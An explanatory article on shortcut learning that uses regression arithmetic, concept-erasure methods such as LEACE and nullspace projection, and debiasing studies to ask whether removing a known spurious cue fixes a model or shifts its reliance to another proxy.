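# Does Removing a Discovered Shortcut Fix a Model or Move It to Another Proxy?

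## What a shortcut is and what removing one can mean

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. A model trained to find cows in photographs may respond to pasture, and a model trained to grade a chatbot's answers may respond to their length. Such a cue works while new data resemble the training data, but fails when it no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have developed many ways to find and suppress these cues, usually hoping the model will then rely on the evidence people meant it to use. The model may instead rely on another shortcut that nobody is monitoring. The outcome depends partly on arithmetic, and a regression with two or three inputs is enough to show most of the possibilities.

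### A cow without its pasture

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The usual example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. It found no animal in one picture of cows by the sea and identified the animals in another only as "mammal".

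Three pictures are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports an experiment with images from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on some of the sites misidentified 19% of the animal images from those sites and 41% of the images from sites it had never seen. Both sets of sites were in the same region and had roughly the same overall mix of species, but the scenes around the animals were different.

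Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, illustrates this with land birds and water birds. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their features, but it is relevant evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as cows standing on grass, from those created by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the water birds. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature, but the one between cows and grass would remain even in a perfectly representative sample.

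A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something else, as grass does for "cow". Removing a proxy is harder than it looks because another feature can replace it. If someone removes the grass, a fence of a kind often found in grassy places can serve as a proxy for the grass.

A model's reliance on a feature is easy to confuse with its encoding of that feature. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. For example, we can test whether a cow classifier relies on grass by pasting the same cow onto sand and checking whether the cow score drops. Encoding is whether an observer can read the feature off the model's internal activations. A simple predictor trained on those activations may be able to tell grass from sand even though the cow score doesn't change with the ground. Evidence that a model encodes a feature is therefore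 not evidence that it relies on it, and a repair that destroys the encoding may not change the model's behaviour if the model never relied on the feature.

### Where a repair can act

The most direct repair is to change the input by masking the grass, painting over it or cropping the picture. Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures, training and testing on tight boxes around the animals. Error fell from 19% to 8% at the familiar sites and from 41% to 20% at the new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at the new sites. The remaining gap may come from background inside the box, or from lighting and camera type, which also differ from site to site, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

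A repair can also change the model's internal representations. Concept erasure alters activations so that a given class of predictor can no longer recover a chosen concept. Ablation switches off a component or feature in the trained model, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value.

Other repairs change the training data or how much each example counts in training. Group-robust retraining reweights or resamples the examples so that the model also does well on groups where the shortcut misleads, such as cows on beaches. Researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. These methods need counterexamples. If every cow in the data stands on grass, reweighting cannot help the model distinguish cows from grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes this limit for Group DRO, a widely used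 group-robust method.

For language models there is a further place to intervene, the reward. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, and then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to earn high scores. If the reward model favours long answers, one can correct its scores and leave the policy's training otherwise alone. (Reward repairs have a formal classification of their own, which belongs with the case of the length penalty.)

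### Four outcomes

Call the cue that a repair aims at the targeted shortcut, and any other shortcut within the model's reach, known or unknown, an off-target shortcut. A repair can then end in four ways:

- The model is fixed. Reliance on the targeted shortcut falls, reliance on off-target shortcuts does not rise, and the model does better where the shortcut used to mislead it.
- Substitution occurs: suppressing the targeted shortcut increases reliance on an off-target one.
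- The repair overcorrects. It takes useful information away along with the shortcut, or reverses the bias, and the model gets worse at the real task.
- Nothing changes, perhaps because the model encoded the cue without relying on it, or because the repair missed some of the places where the cue was available.

Mixtures of these outcomes are common, and the usual test does not tell the outcomes apart. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers typically evaluate a repair by measuring accuracy on data without the known shortcut. A good result shows that the model avoids that shortcut, but not whether it now uses relevant features. The survey warns that removing an identified shortcut can lead a model to exploit unidentified ones.

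### Two cues and a least-squares fit

Suppose a model must tell cows (+1) from camels (−1), which are equally common, and can use two cues, grass under the animal and a fence behind it. Each cue is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The 95% comes from UrbanCars, a set of car images with two misleading cues. The cues are independent given the label, so the fence is no more likely to disagree with the label in images where the grass does.

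The correlation of each cue with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The correlation between the cues is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, since the label is their only link. Least squares predicts the label as a weighted sum of the cues and chooses the weights that make the average squared error smallest. At that point the errors are uncorrelated with each cue, which gives one equation per cue. With g for the weight on grass and f for the weight on the fence:

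g + 0.81f = 0.90

0.81g + f = 0.90

Both weights equal 0.90/1.81, or 0.50. If we delete the grass column and fit again, the only remaining equation is f = 0.90. The model now relies more on the fence, whose weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.90. Flipping the fence from −1 to +1 moves the score by 1.8 instead of 1.0. This is a pure case of substitution. The repaired model uses no grass and classifies 95% of the training pictures correctly, but it misclassifies every picture in which the fence indicates the wrong label.

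That example had no intended feature, so the model could not switch to one. If we add one, the animal's shape, the result depends on how well shape predicts the label. The table gives the least-squares weights, assuming that shape is also independent of the cues given the label.

| Shape agrees with the label | Inputs in the fit | Grass | Fence | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no shape feature) | grass, fence | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
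| (no shape feature) | fence | – | 0.90 | – |
| 95% | grass, fence, shape | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 95% | fence, shape | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | grass, fence, shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 80% | fence, shape | – | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 100% | grass, fence, shape | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When shape is exactly as noisy as the grass and fence cues, least squares gives each of the three a weight of 0.34. Removing the grass raises the weights on shape and the fence to 0.50 each, so the right feature and the remaining shortcut gain equally. When shape is noisier than the cues and matches the label only 80% of the time, most of the freed weight goes to the fence. When shape predicts the label perfectly, least squares uses neither cue even before the grass is removed.

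In the noisy cases, deleting grass multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor (1.45 when shape agrees 95% of the time, 1.73 when it agrees 80%), so the ratio between the fence and shape weights stays the same. Removing one shortcut in this setting therefore does not make the model rely more on the intended feature relative to the other shortcut.

The example also shows how deletion differs from erasure. Deleting the grass column leaves information about grass in the data, because the fence still predicts grass correctly in 90.5% of pictures. Subtracting from shape everything that grass predicts linearly would go further, but it would overcorrect. If shape is 95% accurate, its correlation with the label would fall from 0.90 to 0.29, because most of what shape shares with grass is information about whether there is a cow.

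### The omitted-variable formula

Economists have known the arithmetic of the two-cue example for a long time as omitted-variable bias. Leave out a variable that helps to predict the outcome, and each correlated variable that stays in absorbs part of its effect. For two inputs:

new weight = old weight + dropped weight × slope of the dropped input on the remaining one

In the example, the slope equals the correlation between the cues, 0.81, which gives 0.497 + 0.497 × 0.81 = 0.90. When the model also includes shape, predicting grass from fence and shape together gives each a coefficient of 0.45, and the calculation becomes 0.34 + 0.34 × 0.45 = 0.50.

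Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the formula to risk scores in criminal justice, where designers commonly leave race out of the model to keep it neutral. In their hypothetical, 40 of 50 Black defendants and 15 of 50 white defendants have a criminal record, and the task is to predict who will fail to appear in court. When the regression includes both race and criminal record, having a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. When race is left out, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. The formula explains this increase. Black defendants make up 40 of the 55 people with a record and 10 of the 45 without one, so regressing race on criminal record gives a slope of about 0.505. Multiplying that slope by 33.0 points gives the increase of about 16.6 points.

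Dropping race removed most of its effect on the gap in this example. The average predicted risk was 0.80 for Black and 0.20 for white defendants with race in the model, and 0.67 and 0.32 without it. If the criminal record had kept its original weight, the averages would have been 0.64 and 0.37. So 27 points of the original 60-point gap came from the record and 33 from race. Dropping race eliminated 25 of those 33 points, and the other eight remained because the record gained weight. Yang and Dobbie stress that the weights need not be causal, since the formula is a mechanical link between two regressions. It therefore also suits shortcuts such as grass, which can help a model predict cows without causing them.

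Removal can also make the problem worse. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives a synthetic example with three binary features. The outcome depends mainly on the product of the first two, which together also reveal a person's group. Deleting one of those two and refitting a logistic regression raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

For criminal justice, Yang and Dobbie reject the obvious option of also deleting every input correlated with race, because nearly all inputs correlate with it. A model limited to the few uncorrelated inputs would lose much of its accuracy, and there might be no such inputs.

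### Frozen or refitted

The weight on the fence rose only because the model was refitted. If the grass had been switched off with the weights frozen, the fence would have stayed at 0.50. Similarly, ablation inside a finished network leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas retraining or fine-tuning after the removal lets them grow. This difference in procedure accounts for much of the disagreement one might expect between studies of removal.

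How much refitting matters depends on how the cues overlap. In the table, the surviving weights grow in proportion, so a refitted model makes the same yes-or-no decisions as a frozen one, only with larger scores. The result is different if grass and fence tend to occur together beyond what the label explains, as they do on farms. If their correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.81, and shape matches the label 95% of the time, the full fit gives grass and fence weights of 0.27 each and shape 0.47. When grass is switched off in the frozen model, shape determines the decision whenever it disagrees with fence, as it should. Refitting without grass instead moves almost all of the freed weight to fence, the cue most similar to grass. Fence and shape then both have a weight of 0.50, so they cancel out when they disagree.

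Freezing does not guarantee safety, though. In the model with only grass and fence, the score used to be zero when the two cues disagreed. With grass switched off, the fence alone determines the result for every picture, even though its weight has not changed.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy designed to get the benefit of freezing. It was meant for models that set prices or eligibility, and they tested it on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, a US programme for unemployed workers. The procedure first fits the model with the forbidden variable included, so that the other weights don't absorb its effect. Then, when making predictions, it gives everyone the population average of that variable in place of their own value. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical, every defendant enters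 the formula as 0.5 Black. A criminal record adds 54.1 points for anyone, as it did in the full regression, and two people with the same record receive the same score.

In a linear model, this is the same as fixing a feature at its average value and freezing everything else. It stops the other weights from growing but doesn't shrink them, so the fence's weight in the farm example stays at 0.27. It also requires someone to have measured the forbidden variable, which is easy for a column in a spreadsheet but much harder for a texture spread over thousands of pixels.

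*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) describes a closely related method called train-then-mask, which sets the sensitive feature to the same value for everyone and then readjusts the decision threshold. The method's guarantees cover separable models, in which the other features combine into a single score whose meaning does not depend on the sensitive feature. Linear and logistic regression are separable, but neural networks generally are not. In the paper's experiments, the method still reduced discrimination in a neural network with three hidden layers, although more proxying remained than in the linear classifiers.

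Ghili and colleagues also offer a way to detect substitution, which is to compare how two people from the same group rank under the full model and under the model that lacks the sensitive feature. If their order flips, the remaining weights have shifted to make up for the missing one. The test is useful for detecting changes in the balance among the remaining features, but it misses increases in their weights that don't change how people rank. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical, only one input remains, so no pair can flip, and the test would find nothing even though the weight on a criminal record has risen by almost a third.

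### Why networks take the easy cue

Given a perfect intended feature, least squares ignores the shortcuts, because it finds the best weights in a single step and every feature is equally easy to use. Neural networks lack this property because they have to construct their features during training, and a shortcut can be easier to construct than the intended feature. A network can detect the colour of grass from a handful of pixels, but it needs many layers to detect the shape of a cow in any pose.

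Training does not penalise a network for using a shortcut. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains, the network receives images, labels and a loss to minimise, but no information about how it should solve the task. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant feature, training tends to find the shortcut first, which is known as simplicity bias. Training also favours the shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the cue, because the cue is then the better predictor in the available data, as in the 80% rows of the table. Ease of learning is not the whole explanation, since the survey also cites work in which networks adopted shortcuts that were no easier to learn than the relevant feature.

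A larger network can make the problem worse. Once a network has learned "grass means cow", only the 5% of examples that are exceptions still produce large errors. It could learn about shape from these examples, but a network with enough parameters can memorise them instead and fit the training data perfectly without learning what a cow looks like. If the network is retrained without the grass, the same preference applies to the remaining cues, so it tends to favour a fence that is easier to detect than a cow.

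## Gender erased from word vectors and biographies

In the cow example, grass had its own column, so deleting it took one step. In a language model, a concept such as gender is spread across hundreds of numbers that also encode everything else about a word or a person, so anyone who wants to remove it must first decide where it is.

### One direction out of three hundred

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and differences between vectors often carry meaning too. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did the same arithmetic on 300-number vectors trained on Google News and found the stereotype in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman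 is to Homemaker?*

To remove such stereotypes, they took ten pairs of words such as she/he and mother/father, computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among those differences. Call this direction g, with length 1. The product w·g measures how far the word w leans towards one gender. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part along g and rescaled what was left to length 1:

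w → (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

They then adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarities between neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the repair, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of the softball-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was.

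In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of this indirect association survived. They examined the projected vectors and a second set, which other researchers had trained from scratch to confine gender to one removable coordinate. They labelled words male or female according to which way they leaned in the original vectors, then tested whether those labels could be recovered from the debiased ones.

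| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Special training: before | Special training: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two automatic clusters of the 1,000 most biased words match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicts the gender of 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

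The projection changes word vectors along one direction and leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and those neighbours act as a proxy for the removed gender direction. Some of this clustering would remain even if all the gender bias were removed, because nurses and caregivers do similar work.

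These tests measure encoding, not reliance. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program sorting CVs could learn to rely on such leftover cues to prefer men, but they did not test such a program.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. The dataset has since become a standard test, including for researchers who ablate individual features inside a model.

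They measure bias as the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between the percentages of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. A classifier using word counts correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

They also directly measured how much the classifiers relied on gendered words, by removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she" while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-count classifier, 12.2% with a classifier using averaged word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network.

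De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from all the biographies and trained the classifiers again. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but they still correlated with the share of women in each occupation, at 0.71–0.74 compared with 0.82–0.86 before. Separate classifiers, trained to guess gender from the cleaned text, were right 65.5% of the time using word counts and 68.2% using a neural network. Chance was 50%, because the researchers had balanced men and women within each occupation.

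Gender was still recoverable, and the neural network appears to have used it to classify occupations. The network assigns each word an attention weight, which sets how much the word contributes to its summary of the biography. After the deletion, the retrained network gave more weight to the word "women" in every occupation, and somewhat more to "wife" and "husband". This looks like substitution, as the omitted-variable formula would predict. When the researchers showed the retrained network a text containing "she", it also gave that word far more weight than the original network had, even though the word was absent from its training data. They attribute this to the word vectors, through which the network can learn about words it has not seen.

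Attention weights are weaker evidence than the pronoun swap because they do not show how much the prediction would change without the word. The remaining gaps are also ambiguous, because men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms. If they do, a classifier that recognises one specialism better than another will produce a gap without using gender itself.

De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that removing all the correlated words would not be feasible.

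### Projecting until nothing linear is left

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, left the text alone and worked on the vectors that a model computes from it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, uses a series of classifiers to find the directions to remove:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a direction, w.
2. Subtract from each vector x its part along w, giving x − (w·x)w/‖w‖². The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.
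3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier beats always guessing the more common gender.

Removing learned directions worked much better than removing chosen ones. After the researchers removed ten directions defined by word pairs such as she/he, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten learned directions instead lowered accuracy to 54.4%, and removing 35 lowered it to 49.3%. The kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also dropped to chance, but a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy.

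For the biographies, they took vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, removed the directions of 300 classifiers, and then fitted an occupation classifier. The typical gap (the root mean square over occupations) fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With summed word vectors, the correlation between gap and share of women fell to 0.425, even though every "she" was still in the text. When names and pronouns were deleted instead, the correlation was 0.71.

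Gender can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable within one occupation, such as among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each gender classifier only on members of one randomly chosen occupation.

Removing gender from word vectors may not require hundreds of rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed just one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two genders. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the words' neighbourhoods less.

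### Why equal averages are enough

A theorem explains why one direction can suffice. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear predictors of a concept do no better than a constant guess exactly when every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the concept. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. For gender coded as Z = 1 or 0, the covariance with coordinate Xᵢ is

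Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

so zero covariance means that men and women have the same average vector.

This is sufficient because a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If men and women share an average vector, they also share an average score. By Jensen's inequality, spreading scores around their average never reduces the expected loss when the loss is convex, so giving everyone the average score does at least as well.

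Equal means for the two groups are also necessary. Suppose some coordinate is higher on average for women. Adding a tiny weight on that coordinate to the best constant guess shifts scores slightly in the right direction for both groups. This lowers the expected cross-entropy, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

Many transformations make the covariance zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance:

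r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, and W "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a two-valued concept such as gender, the formula is equivalent to two rounds of ordinary regression. The first predicts gender from the whole vector. The second regresses each coordinate on that prediction and keeps the average plus the part that the prediction does not explain. The procedure needs no iterative training and removes a single dimension.

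With the occupation classifier frozen, LEACE reduced the typical gap on BERT vectors of the biographies from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Freezing and refitting thus gave different results again, this time in a real model. Refitting changed only the classifier's weights, so linear predictors still could not find gender in the erased vectors. The weights had shifted towards features that the theorem permits but that still differ between men and women in the same occupation.

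### Outside the guarantee

The theorem covers linear predictors only. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied linear erasure to word vectors and BERT vectors. Kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. The researchers also built erasers that each targeted a particular kernel, but these failed against other kernels.

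Nonlinear traces of gender matter even if the final classifier is linear, because the network's earlier layers are nonlinear. After gender is erased at one layer, a later layer can recompute it from those traces and encode it linearly. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer, from first to last. Each eraser changes the input to later layers, so they fit each new one on activations that the earlier erasers have already altered. They tested the method by removing part-of-speech information, not gender, from language models, and they leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

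The guarantee of zero covariance also applies only to the dataset used to fit the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in *Null It Out* that their method, too, assumes new data comes from the same distribution. If the link between gender and occupation changes, the eraser subtracts the wrong amount.

### The cost of a true correlation

Gender and occupation are correlated, so a vector that describes someone's occupation well also contains information about their gender. Perfect linear erasure has to remove that information too.

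In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, 90% of the surgeons are men and 90% of the nurses are women. Each vector has two coordinates. Coordinate b is gender, +1 for men and −1 for women. Coordinate a is an occupational signal that averages +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, with noise of standard deviation 1. Gender and occupation have a correlation of 0.8, so LEACE sets b to zero and replaces a with a − 0.8b. The new a averages 0.2 for male surgeons, 1.8 for female surgeons, −0.2 for female nurses and −1.8 for male nurses. Men and women both average zero, as the theorem requires, but the typical surgeon, a man, is now hard to tell from the typical nurse, a woman, because their averages differ by only 0.4.

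The table shows how the best linear classifier performs on each version of the data.

| Input to the classifier | Male surgeons recognised | Female surgeons recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational signal and gender | 98% | 46% | 93% |
| Occupational signal only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Both coordinates after LEACE | 58% | 96% | 62% |

Deleting the gender coordinate fixes this model. A probe could still predict gender from a, since most surgeons are men, but the classifier treats men and women alike. Erasure meets the stricter standard but overcorrects, which lowers accuracy and reverses the bias. The same eraser would also fail on new data in which women made up half of each occupation. There, a − 0.8b would have a correlation of −0.49 with gender, entirely because of the eraser.

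Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and most occupations are less lopsided, so the damage is usually milder, but it grows with the correlation between the removed attribute and the label. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this by removing race, as indicated by dialect, from a tweet sentiment classifier. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, the gap between the groups fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%.

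Methods that train a classifier, or probe, to locate the concept can also damage task features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups can use task features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. If a task feature helps to separate the hardest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. The probe's direction then mixes concept and task, so projecting it out damages the task features and blends the concept into what remains.

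To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier's behaviour unchanged. One of the classifiers judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to be removed was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated nullspace projection eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing.

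Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted concept. The classifier did not rely on length at first, but the removal made it do so. By the time accuracy began to drop, a common signal to stop, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

This result also undermines the popular practice of testing whether a model relies on a concept by erasing it and treating any drop in performance as proof. Kumar and colleagues found such drops in classifiers that were not using the concept. LEACE does not use a trained probe, but the surgeon example shows that it still removes task information when the concept and task are correlated.

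### Protecting the task, or matching whole distributions

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE, reduces the vectors' covariance with the concept to zero while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. In the surgeon example, SPLICE multiplies the surviving signal by about 2.8. Male surgeons move from 0.2 to 0.56 and female surgeons from 1.8 to 5, so a refitted classifier makes the same decisions as before.

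Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If two erasers remove the same subspace, refitting a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions with either one. The extra condition can help only if the classifier stays frozen or the refit includes a penalty. With a penalty, SPLICE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE at telling professors from other people in the biographies when gender and occupation were strongly correlated in the training data but not in the test data.

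For the frozen case, they erased occupational stereotypes from the last layer of Llama language models while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, before erasure, each one-point rise in a profession's male-stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, both slightly below the neutral value of 1. The multiplier for factual gender started at 15.71, then fell to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE. SPLICE therefore kept more of the factual signal, but preserving a covariance did not keep the model's behaviour unchanged. Similar projections have also been used to repair reward models.

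A stricter approach is to make the entire distribution of vectors the same for men and women, not only the average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this by searching for a projection that minimises a statistical distance between the two distributions. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more information. With 50 dimensions left, a neural network identified the gender of a biography's subject 54.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% before erasure and 53.5% by chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation.

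Even with gender almost unrecoverable at 50 dimensions, the typical gap between men and women was 0.082, about half the original 0.156. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable. Suppose there are only two occupations, with different shares of women, and the erased vectors have the same distribution for men and women overall. If the distributions for men and women also matched within each occupation, the two occupations would have identical distributions, and the vectors would carry no information about occupation. Hiding gender overall therefore means either leaving differences within occupations or destroying the occupational signal. With 28 occupations the constraint is looser, but the tradeoff remains.

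A gap can persist when gender is nearly unrecoverable, and in the surgeon example it vanished while gender was still easy to guess. So neither the gap nor a probe's accuracy measures whether a classifier uses gender. The pronoun swap does measure this for pronouns, since it shows how the prediction changes when they do. For cues that can't be swapped cleanly, Kumar and colleagues propose training a second classifier on data where the concept never varies, then comparing the two classifiers' accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses. A large difference in either direction suggests that the concept still affects the original classifier's decisions.

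## Text classifiers with a second, hidden shortcut

A biography contains too many cues to gender to list, so it is hard to tell whether a repaired classifier has started to use a different one. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data themselves. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) planted two shortcuts in each of six text tasks, debiased classifiers against only one, and measured reliance on both, much as the UrbanCars study did with images.

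### Six tasks and two planted cues

Every example consists of two texts and a yes-or-no label. In three of the tasks, the texts are sequences of ten numbers. The classifier must judge whether the first sequence starts with a larger number than the second (Find Greater Number), compare the sums of each sequence's first five numbers (Sum Numbers), or judge whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 (Factorization). The other three tasks use sentences. The classifier must tell synonyms from antonyms (Lexical Inference), judge whether a statement built with "and" and "or" follows from a list of names (Logical Inference), or work out who a pronoun refers to (Commonsense Inference).

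The targeted shortcut is a single token. In the number tasks, a 1 tends to appear in one class and a 2 in the other. The hidden shortcut is an overlap between the two texts, whose last numbers match in one class and whose second-to-last numbers match in the other. The sentence tasks have similar cues, such as "like" or "love" in place of "hate", and added phrases that match or differ between the two sentences.

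Ravichander and colleagues measured a classifier's reliance on a cue by counting how often its predictions agreed with the cue when the cue was unrelated to the right answer. A score of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and a score of 1 means the classifier always follows it.

### Three ways to discount a known cue

All three debiasing methods use a helper that predicts the label from the targeted shortcut alone. The helper gives the correct label a probability p, which might be 0.9 when the shortcut suggests the correct label, 0.1 when it suggests the wrong one, and 0.5 when it is absent.

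- **Reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p. Examples that the cue gets right count for 0.1, those without the cue for 0.5, and those where it misleads for 0.9.
- **Product of experts** multiplies the helper's probabilities by the classifier's during training and rescales them to sum to 1. If the classifier is undecided on an example that the helper gets right, the combined prediction is already 0.9. The push to change the classifier's score is then only a fifth as strong as it would be without the helper. After training, the classifier works alone.
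- **Confidence regularisation** first trains an ordinary classifier and then trains a second one to imitate a less confident version of it. If the ordinary classifier gives a label probability z, the target becomes z^(1−p) / (z^(1−p) + (1−z)^(1−p)). A prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.57 when the cue points the right way and 0.81 when the cue is absent.

None of these adjustments depends on the hidden shortcut. An example that the hidden shortcut predicts correctly therefore keeps its full influence unless the targeted shortcut also predicts it correctly.

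### What the classifiers used instead

The table shows the results for reweighting, with BERT as the classifier. Accuracy is for test examples that contain neither cue, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Targeted cue: before → after | Hidden cue: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Greater Number | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sum Numbers | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.904 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
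| Factorization | 0.979 → 0.501 | 0.687 → 0.995 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Lexical Inference | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical Inference | 0.847 → 0.492 | 0.637 → 0.904 | 100% → 99.7% |
| Commonsense Inference | 0.924 → 0.474 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

In every task, reweighting almost completely removed the targeted shortcut, but reliance on the hidden one rose. Someone who knew only about the targeted shortcut would have seen its score fall to chance and concluded that the repair had worked.

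The accuracy figures would not have revealed the shortcut either. After reweighting, the Logical Inference classifier solved 99.7% of the problems without cues, but when the hidden overlap cue was present, its predictions agreed with the cue 90.4% of the time. The cue was right in only half of those cases, so the classifier must have followed it in at least 81% of the cases where the cue was wrong. The classifier had learned the logic but usually followed the cue instead when it was present. A test set without cues cannot detect this, so the test has to include examples where the cue and the right answer disagree.

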